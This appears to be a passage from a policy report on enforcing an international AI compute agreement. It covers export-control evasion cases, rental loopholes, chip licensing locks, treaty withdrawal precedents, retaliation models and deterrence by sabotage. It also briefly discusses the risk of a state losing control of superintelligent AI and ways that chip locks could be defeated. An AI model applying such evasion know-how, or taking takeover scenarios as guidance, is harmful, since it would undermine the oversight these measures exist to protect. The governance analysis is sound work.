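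Even successful sanctions are slow. In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut off much of Iran's oil trade and banking, and Iran accepted an interim nuclear deal in November 2013. In the meantime, it roughly doubled its installed centrifuges. A penalty that takes 20 months to produce an agreement would be too slow to stop a training run that lasts 290 days.

### Megaspeed and the delay before penalties

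The US controls on AI chips date from 2022. Evading them breaks American law rather than a treaty, but they are the closest evidence of how companies would get around a limit on compute and how quickly a government would react.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk cites reports that it bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. The US government's response went as follows:

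| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an inquiry |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American agents and Singapore police visit the company and interview its chief executive |
| Afterwards | Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 16 November 2026 | Both departments publish this history |
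| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List |

Companies on the Entity List need a licence to obtain American exports, and officials will probably deny it. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement of 16 November announced no charges against Megaspeed.

The inquiry began sometime in 2024, so the listing came 23 to 35 months later, and about 17 months after agents visited the company. In 17 months, 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP and most of another. Nvidia, by contrast, stopped its own sales about a month after the request for records. A treaty could take advantage of this speed by requiring chipmakers to suspend deliveries as soon as inspectors open a case. It would also need a way to compensate chipmakers for the money they lose if the suspicion proves wrong.

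Lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing several Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The two departments said that reports of the case contained inaccurate information. They listed Megaspeed only after a scandal over its links to Nvidia had drawn news coverage.

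The weak factor in the deterrence condition was r, the chance of a response. The US government detected suspicious activity in 2024, but for much of the time afterward it also wanted a trade truce with China. A compute agreement would create the same conflict, because the accuser would nearly always want something else from the suspected party. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* describes a bill by Senator Pete Ricketts that would have forced a decision on listing Megaspeed within 30 days. Such a deadline makes officials answer for failing to impose a penalty, though it doesn't guarantee that they will impose one.

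Officials also disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that Commerce had left out a clause extending such bans to foreign-made goods, and that most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. A spokesman for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips were made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers these chips worldwide, so the bureau seems to have the better case.

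Shell companies are a more serious weakness. A blacklisted owner can set up a new firm that isn't on any list. The rule on companies at least half-owned by listed firms would have made this harder, but after the truce with China it was suspended until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). According to a notice in the Federal Register, the officials in charge can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Majority voting makes it easier to keep up with new companies, but the unanimity requirement may leave a company that has changed its behaviour with little chance of removal.

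Singapore also had to investigate whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere, and Malaysia had to investigate whether chips had left its territory. Neither country was the suspected buyer, but inspectors could not trace the chips without their help. China's foreign ministry called the American actions an abuse of export controls and promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*.

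The US government can also prosecute people who smuggle chips. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecution may deter businesspeople who risk prison, but it has little effect on officials who order a secret programme and never leave their own country.

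### Kimi K3 and the rental loophole

A company that can't buy chips can rent them abroad. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched its leading American rivals, a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government rejected the accusation, and The Straits Times reported that Moonshot had not responded to it.

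The accusation covers both smuggling chips, which broke US law, and renting them, which many companies believed was legal. ChinaTalk cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled these chips. If DePue is right, Chinese companies trained on hardware they couldn't lawfully import, but his evidence doesn't show which of them broke the law.

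The confusion dates from October 2023, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS didn't say whether the ban covered renting chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also advised that its rules didn't apply to selling computing power, since the seller shipped nothing to the customer. Soon after the ban, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

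On 16 November 2026, 37 months after the gap opened, BIS issued a rule against such rentals. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier must presume that the forbidden use is taking place unless it can resolve the doubt.

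BIS now maintains that the 2023 ban covered renting all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. A state accused of breaching a treaty could have a strong defence if it showed that the accuser's own officials had described the conduct as lawful. This problem is less likely under the MIRI draft, which limits where chips may be and what they may do, regardless of who rents them.

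The new rule could have a large effect. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use for their most advanced models, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. It expects China's stock of such compute to fall a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every tenth of this rented compute that the rule removes. Removing half would put the stock five to six months further behind, though the gap in what China's models can do would probably grow by less.

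The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. The company that owns the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a firm with a leading short-video platform. BIS would have to find out whether that firm was using its chips to recommend videos or to train a new model. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States.

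The threshold would be much too high for a compute agreement. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. It is also unclear whether the rule requires a data centre to add together the computing power it sells to separate Chinese customers. If it doesn't, several companies could each rent just under the threshold at the same site.

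The United States has also warned countries hosting these data centres that it may restrict imports from them or blacklist companies there if they tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such threats give host governments a reason to cooperate with investigators, but punishing Malaysia for a Chinese company's conduct would also make its government less willing to share what it knows.

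### Chips that stop working without a licence

Most sanctions require governments to act after a breach. Some researchers would prefer chips that stop working by themselves unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this "offline licensing" among the controls that could pause AI development. The regulator sends the owner a digital code for each chip, and the chip checks that the code is genuine. The chip then runs without an internet connection until the licence expires.

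A licence could cover a number of operations instead of a number of days. A licence for 10^19 operations would last a busy H100 about seven hours. In that time, ten thousand chips would complete 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's limit, and would then need new licences to continue. Week-long licences would be far less useful, because the same cluster could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

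If several states had to approve each renewal, none of them would have to trust a single regulator. The voting rule would then decide who could stop whom:

| Approval needed | Who could stop a suspected party's chips |
|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | Either of them alone |
| Any three of five states | Any three that refuse |
| Any one of five states | Only all five together |

Requiring both powers to approve licence renewals would reverse the effect of the veto in the MIRI draft's council. As with snapback, the accuser could impose the penalty alone, because the suspected party would need the accuser's consent to keep computing. The penalty would also reach undiscovered clusters, since hidden chips would need renewals too. States could refuse to renew the licence of any chip whose owner had not shown it to inspectors.

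None of this works on the about 20 million AI chips already in use unless their owners install the lock. James Petrie, who published a design for it in 2024, thought a software update could add it to some existing chips, possibly including the H100, within a year. But a state hiding a cluster would not install the update, and Scher and colleagues make the same objection to remote checks in general. China could also make chips without the lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that controls built into hardware are among the least ready of their proposals.

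Attackers would also target the lock. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat his version, though he thought it could be difficult to do this reliably to thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue licences for a secret programme. A mistake or an attack that blocked renewals could shut down hospitals, banks and power companies that had broken no rules. Longer licences would give those users time to recover, but would also let a violator keep training for longer.

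Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia answered that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Chinese companies might reasonably fear that the United States would refuse renewals during a trade dispute, and American companies would fear the same from China.

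Both governments would probably also demand an exemption for military chips, since neither would let a possible enemy switch those chips off in a war. A state could then hide a forbidden training run in an exempt military data centre.

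## Suspending the agreement, resuming training or withdrawing

States that impose sanctions for a breach still follow the limits on AI training themselves. If the sanctions fail, they may decide that it is too risky to keep doing so while a rival exceeds the limits. They could then suspend the agreement, break part of it as a countermeasure, or withdraw. Any of these steps would let them train larger models, but would also affect states that have done nothing wrong.

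### What international law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets general rules for suspending and ending treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 60 lets states suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach, which means either an unlawful rejection of the whole treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above the threshold would qualify, but three servers that a state forgot to declare probably would not.

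If a treaty has only two parties, the injured party can decide alone how to respond to a breach. With more parties, all the others can act together against the violator, or a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Neither option suits a compute agreement well. Dozens of governments would take too long to agree, and the United States could not resume training in relation to China alone, because the resulting model would affect everyone.

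Article 60 also lets any party suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a compute agreement would probably count too. But every other party could use the same right, so one proven breach could release them all.

A state that wants to suspend the agreement must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Accusers would surely claim urgency, because a forbidden training run may last only days. A state can also lose the right to suspend if it learns of a breach and then acts as though it accepts that the treaty is unaffected. A government that delays a finding to bargain should therefore state in writing that it reserves the right to suspend.

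Countermeasures don't require a material breach, but the International Law Commission's articles restrict them. They must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they must end when the violator complies. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. A countermeasure excuses the injured state only from obligations it owes the violator, so a state that resumed training would still be breaching its obligations to every other party.

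| Response | What it requires | Effect on the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A material breach and notice | The treaty survives, but some or all duties lapse for a time |
| Termination | A material breach and, in a larger treaty, the agreement of all the other parties | Duties end permanently |
| Countermeasure | Any breach, a prior demand and a proportionate response | Duties to innocent parties continue |
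| Withdrawal | Usually notice and a reason that the leaving state judges for itself | The remaining parties stay bound to one another |

States that get these rules wrong can put themselves in breach. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, and Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river to its own power plant. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the notice was premature, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted any water. It also held that the later diversion, which took most of the river, was too drastic to be a lawful countermeasure. By the same reasoning, a state could not end a compute agreement merely because a rival was preparing to break it. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by making an undeclared cluster a breach even if no training has started.

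### The missile treaty with Russia

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

In 2013 American officials told Russia privately that they suspected it of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The State Department made the accusation public in July 2014 but did not name the missile, and Russian officials complained that they had too little detail to investigate. American officials replied that they had given Russia plenty of detail in private. They did not publish the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017.

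The treaty's commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017, but neither meeting settled anything. By early 2017, American officials were saying that Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it, despite the talks. In December 2017, the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the programme, with no visible effect.

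Russia also accused the United States of breaches, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles and that some American drones and practice targets counted as banned missiles. The United States rejected all the charges. Because no inspections were in force, neither side could offer neutral evidence.

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's other members endorsed the finding. In January Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch container and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit, but a stationary container can't show how far a missile flies. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations in reply. The treaty ended on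 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

Russia admitted nothing in response to the private complaints. The public finding did not stop the deployment, but years of diplomacy probably helped win the allies' support. Withdrawal let the United States build its own missiles but removed none of Russia's. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did first, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

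The United States took about six years to go from its first complaint to withdrawal, partly because the missile gave Russia a useful but not decisive advantage. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another.

### New START

New START, a 2010 nuclear treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The pandemic interrupted inspections, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

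On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. Russia alleged non-compliance by the United States (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), and Putin also complained about American support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, so in practice it suspended inspections and the exchange of data.

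The United States responded in kind. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly figures on its nuclear forces. In June it stopped notifying Russia of missile movements, stopped sharing flight-test data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures, and it also kept to the numerical limits.

Russia's suspension did not end American support for Ukraine. The American countermeasures stopped Russia from receiving data while giving none, and left the treaty's limits in place for almost three more years, but they did not persuade Russia to resume participation. The United States also became less sure that Russia was observing the limits. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

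Keeping nuclear limits without inspections was tolerable for a while because satellites can count missile silos and submarines, and loading extra warheads takes time. The same approach would work badly for a compute agreement because a data centre can quickly switch to a forbidden run. During a dispute, the two powers would be safer allowing each other somewhat larger training runs while keeping inspectors at every declared site.

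### How long retaliation should last

If both powers resume training when the evidence suggests a breach, they must decide when to stop again, knowing that the evidence may have been wrong.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in "Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information" (*Econometrica*, 1984). The firms in their model agree to limit output to keep prices high, but they can't see how much their rivals sell. If the price falls, a firm can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers have bought less. So whenever the price falls below a set level, all the firms start a price war, and after a fixed time they return to the agreement.

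The same rule can apply to training. In this example, Gan's payoffs are monthly scores of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for successful cheating. Monitoring raises an alarm in 5 per cent of months when nobody cheats and in 30 per cent of months when one side does. After any alarm, both sides train openly for T months and then stop.

False alarms come after 20 months of restraint on average, so if nobody cheats each side's long-run score is

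average = 1.0 + 1.5 × 20 ÷ (20 + T)

A month of cheating gains 0.7 points and raises the chance of an alarm by 25 percentage points. An alarm costs each side T months at 1.0 instead of the average. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

0.25 × T × (average − 1.0) > 0.7

| Length of the race after an alarm | Share of time in restraint | Average monthly score | Expected loss from a month of cheating | Does cheating pay? |
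|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 2.43 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 2 months | 91% | 2.36 | 0.68 | Yes, just |
| 3 months | 87% | 2.30 | 0.98 | No |
| 12 months | 63% | 1.94 | 2.81 | No |
| 5 years | 25% | 1.38 | 5.63 | No |
| Permanent | 0% in the long run | 1.00 | 7.50 | No |

The scores for one- and two-month races are what the parties would get if nobody cheated, but races that short give each party a reason to cheat. A three-month race is long enough to deter cheating. A longer race wastes more of the agreement's benefits on deterrence that isn't needed.

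Permanent retaliation deters cheating best, but it also means that the first false alarm ends the agreement, on average after 20 months. Even if both governments are entirely honest, the chance of going five years without a false alarm is less than 5 per cent.

Under Green and Porter's rule, nobody cheats if the threat works, so every alarm is false and both sides know it. They have to race anyway, because cheating would be worthwhile if alarms had no consequences. Real officials would be strongly tempted to excuse each alarm, and after a few excuses the threat would no longer deter anyone.

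There is some evidence that rivals can follow such a pattern. Porter found in a 1983 study that American railways carrying grain in the 1880s alternated between agreed prices and price wars. Their cartel survived several of these wars, which a rule of permanent retaliation would not have allowed.

Forgiveness can make the races less common. Under tit-for-tat, the strategy made famous by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, each side copies the other's last move. This works well when both sides can see accurately what the other did. After a false alarm, though, the accuser retaliates, the accused retaliates in return, and the two can continue this way for a long time. When Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of such strategies in "Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations" (*Nature*, 1992), a more generous version that sometimes let an offence pass eventually did better.

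A forgiving compute agreement could require alarms from two independent sources in the same month before the parties respond. With the same error rates for each source, false alarms would fall to 0.25 per cent of months, or one in about 33 years. The parties would have to race for six months after an alarm to deter cheating, but they would spend more than 98 per cent of the time observing the limits. However, both sources would detect a cheater in the same month only 9 per cent of the time. A secret programme would run for 11 months on average before anyone responded, nearly as long as the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's main example.

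With better monitoring, the parties can avoid that choice. If a single source still detected 30 per cent of cheating but raised false alarms in only 1 per cent of months, a two-month race would be enough, and the parties would again exercise restraint 98 per cent of the time. Spending money to reduce false alarms would therefore help the agreement more than making a harsher threat.

### Why resumed training is a poor punishment

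Firms can largely undo a price war by raising their prices again, but states can't undo a training race the same way, because both sides keep what they have learned and the models they have trained.

In the example with three-month races, a decade of false alarms would add up to almost 16 months of unrestricted development. In Gan's model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Two honest governments could therefore get most of the way to the AI they feared through a series of supposedly temporary races. Later races would also be faster if both sides had added chips since the previous one.

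A threat to resume training deters a rival only if the injured state would really carry it out. Gan gives a condition for this:

chance of surviving a race × value of the control regained > extra development cost + added risk of catastrophe × value of everything else at stake

In Gan's illustration, restarting regains control worth 2 points and the chance of surviving a race is 60 per cent, so the left side is 1.2. Development costs an extra 0.6 points. A race between two countries adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and everything else at stake is worth 1 point, so the right side is 0.8. The left side is larger, so the injured state does better to restart. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 60 per cent instead of 40, the left side would fall to 0.8 and the right side would rise to 1.0, so the injured state would do better to let the rival continue.

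Gan finds that a lower risk of catastrophe from a race makes the threat believable sooner but reduces what each country gains from the agreement. At a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but neither country gains enough to keep paying for the monitoring beyond the first few days. At 80 per cent, the threat becomes believable only after about six months, and the agreement can hold from then until about month 10, though all these dates depend on invented payoffs.

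Resuming training is also hard to justify under the law on countermeasures. Training a model is hard to undo, and the model may endanger countries that had no part in the dispute. Even while a treaty is lawfully suspended, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, and training a model that made the limits pointless could well be such an act.

An injured state could instead resume only part of its work. If inspectors estimated that the violator had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the injured state might use up to the same amount for training at a declared site, with inspectors from other countries present. That would be easier to defend as proportionate, but if the violator's model was dangerous, it would produce another dangerous model. The limit would also depend on an estimate that inspectors may not be able to make.

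A state that suspects a breach could prepare to train without starting, by reserving chips, testing code and keeping a team ready. This would shorten the delay before a full response and would not create a new model. The rival might still see the preparations as a sign of an imminent breach, so inspectors would need to confirm that the chips were idle.

### North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty

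Withdrawal normally requires less proof than suspension. Many arms treaties let a party leave, without anyone else's agreement, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and did not need to accuse Russia of anything. The next day, Russia renounced START II, a separate agreement on nuclear arms, in response.

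A state withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to all the parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. Following talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it had only one more day to wait. Finke reports that North Korea cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution.

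Governments never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Many do not recognise it, and the United States still lists North Korea as violating the treaty. At the next meeting of the parties, the chairman held North Korea's nameplate so that no one would have to decide whether the country was still a member.

The uncertainty did not slow North Korea down. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it kept the reactor and spent fuel it had acquired as a member. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal. Five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract the announcement, which it has not done.

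Drafters of a compute agreement could easily prevent the dispute over the one remaining day of notice by stating that any new notice restarts the full period. Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty doesn't erase responsibility for earlier breaches, but someone still has to enforce that responsibility. It is much harder to prevent a departing state from keeping the means of a breach.

### Four months' notice or twelve

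| Agreement | Notice to leave | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 3 months | Leaving state must explain its reasons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 6 months | Leaving state must explain its reasons |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No reason required |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | One party's exit ends the treaty for all |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Allowed only after extraordinary events |
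| MIRI draft | 12 months | Leaving state gives up its chip clusters |

The MIRI draft addresses the North Korean problem. During the 12 months, a departing state must move its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. It would remain open to attack under the draft's clause on protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want barriers to leaving because one state's exit might lead others to race.

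Finke recommends a much shorter notice period because of a different danger: a state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build a data centre. The members would need to be free to train before it caught up. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so Finke proposes that as the notice period. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study that Finke cites allow a shorter one.

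The four-month figure depends on members having no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track new chips closely, as Scher and colleagues propose, they would be warned earlier and could accept a longer notice period. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. With or without that clause, the proposed agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for raising the limit or extended the agreement by two more years.

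A four-month notice period would give the remaining members little protection against a large state that left with its hardware. With 100,000 H100s, that state could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run 29 days after its notice expired, or about five months after announcing its exit. Under the MIRI draft, it would have no large clusters left by then if it complied.

A state that has decided to race has little reason to surrender its chips. It could reject the agreement openly and keep them, as North Korea kept its reactor. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They suggest that worried parties could install switches that let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Their draft agreement requires neither measure, so removing the chips would depend on the departing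 state's cooperation or on force.

The surrender rule is also unfair to a state that leaves because another has cheated. If China broke the agreement and the United States withdrew in response, the United States would have to disable its clusters or send them to a place that China, as a member of the Executive Council, had also approved. American officials would almost certainly suspend the agreement under Article 60 instead. Drafters could waive the surrender for a party that leaves after an independent panel has found another party in material breach. The waiver would leave a powerful state free to race to develop AI, but inspectors could stay at its data centres throughout the notice period, which they probably could not do if the state left without notice.

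## Sabotage and military force

If other states respond by resuming training or withdrawing from the agreement, the violator's project can still continue. If sanctions have also failed, other governments can stop the project only through cyber operations or by seizing or destroying its chips. Evidence on how that might work comes from the MIRI draft, a debate among strategists about deterrence, and past attacks on nuclear sites.

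### What the MIRI draft allows

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any party take protective actions against a state or other actor that is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target doesn't have to be a party. The article sets these conditions:

| Subject | Condition | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Credible evidence" of a violation under way or imminent | No definition, and the attacker judges it |
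| Last resort | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first | Emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" |
| Proportionality | The action is necessary and proportionate, and limits harm to civilians | Only "wherever practical" |
| Purpose | No conquest, regime change or wider military aims | None |
| Public statement | The attacker names its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping | May wait until security permits |
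| End | The coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the violator gives up its chips, or the attacker decides the threat is over | None |
| Reprisals | Other parties don't retaliate against "measured" actions | Non-parties have promised nothing |
| Review | The Executive Council examines every action afterwards | The United States and China each have a veto |

The draft sets almost the same standard for an attack as for a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information", although a mistaken attack does far more harm than a mistaken inspection. Unlike an inspection, an attack needs no prior approval or finding.

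The last-resort rule would seldom delay an attack on a large cluster. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, so nearly every case of that size would be time-sensitive. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days, which is long enough for a government to appeal to the Security Council but too short for sanctions to work.

Most treaties leave force out of the text. Scher and colleagues included it because they think an open threat deters better, and because a written article can also set limits. The most useful limit is probably the public statement. A government that says what would make it stop gives the target a way to end the attack, and will find it harder to add new aims later.

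The ban on reprisals is much less realistic, because it applies only if the original action was measured, and a government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to consider the attack measured.

Reviewing attacks afterwards would restrain only some attackers. If a smaller party bombed a neighbour's data centre without good reason, the United States and China could together make it surrender chips or call for sanctions. But either could veto a decision against itself.

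States have also faced little punishment for attacks that others condemned at once. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. The United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months.

Drafters could strengthen the review by requiring an attacker to submit its evidence to the technical body before it attacks. This would take hours at most. The attacker could not improve its case afterwards, and inspectors could compare the evidence with what they find at the site.

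### Deterrence by sabotage

Scher and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will make attacks unnecessary. The best-known argument of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They consider a race without a treaty, in which one state is close to having the only superintelligent AI. They argue that this state could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals have a strong reason to disable the project. Each state can foresee this, so none should expect to finish such a project.

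The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The responses they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, military strikes and wider hostilities. They think strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. States would agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from a commercial service. They would also promise not to fortify their data centres, since a project that nobody could disable would alarm its rivals.

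MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with an AI race. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If π is 10 per cent, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 910. If D doubles, the prize must exceed 1,810, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, D has no effect on the decision to press ahead, because a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely. Fear of disaster therefore restrains nobody, and some other threat would have to do so.

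Sabotage may not be a large enough threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote an objection from analysts at RAND: a state that gives in loses its project, and a state that defies the threat and suffers sabotage loses much the same. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, G the gain from finishing it, and K its cost. Defiance pays when

(1 − q) × G > K

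Suppose the project costs $100 billion and would bring the $8 trillion gain used earlier to test sanctions. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 98.75 per cent of the time to deter the project. If the gain were $500 billion, a success rate just above 80 per cent would be enough.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably do no more than delay a project, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. To threaten more than delay, a state would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to start a war.

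Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful. A state that fears sabotage must divert money from research to protection. If it also refuses all transparency, its rivals learn something about its intentions. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might abandon a project that was likely to fail, even if the possible gain seemed to justify the risk.

### Red lines and poor visibility

Deterrence requires the other side to know roughly what would trigger an attack. The main trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI thinks this trigger comes too late to leave a safe margin. The automation of AI research also increases gradually, so a state could keep taking steps that were each too small to justify an attack.

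Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

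MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A compute agreement sets such a line, and its limits are far easier to monitor than the automation of research. But an early red line makes a threat of force less believable. Companies had already released models above the MIRI draft's limit by 2025, so Chinese leaders would hardly expect the United States to risk a war over another such model.

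A government can misjudge whether a rival has crossed even a clear line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. Senior American officials said the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised them. If each side also fears the other will attack by mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

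Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it complies. Arnold objects that such tools don't yet exist.

### Dispersed sites and the danger of escalation

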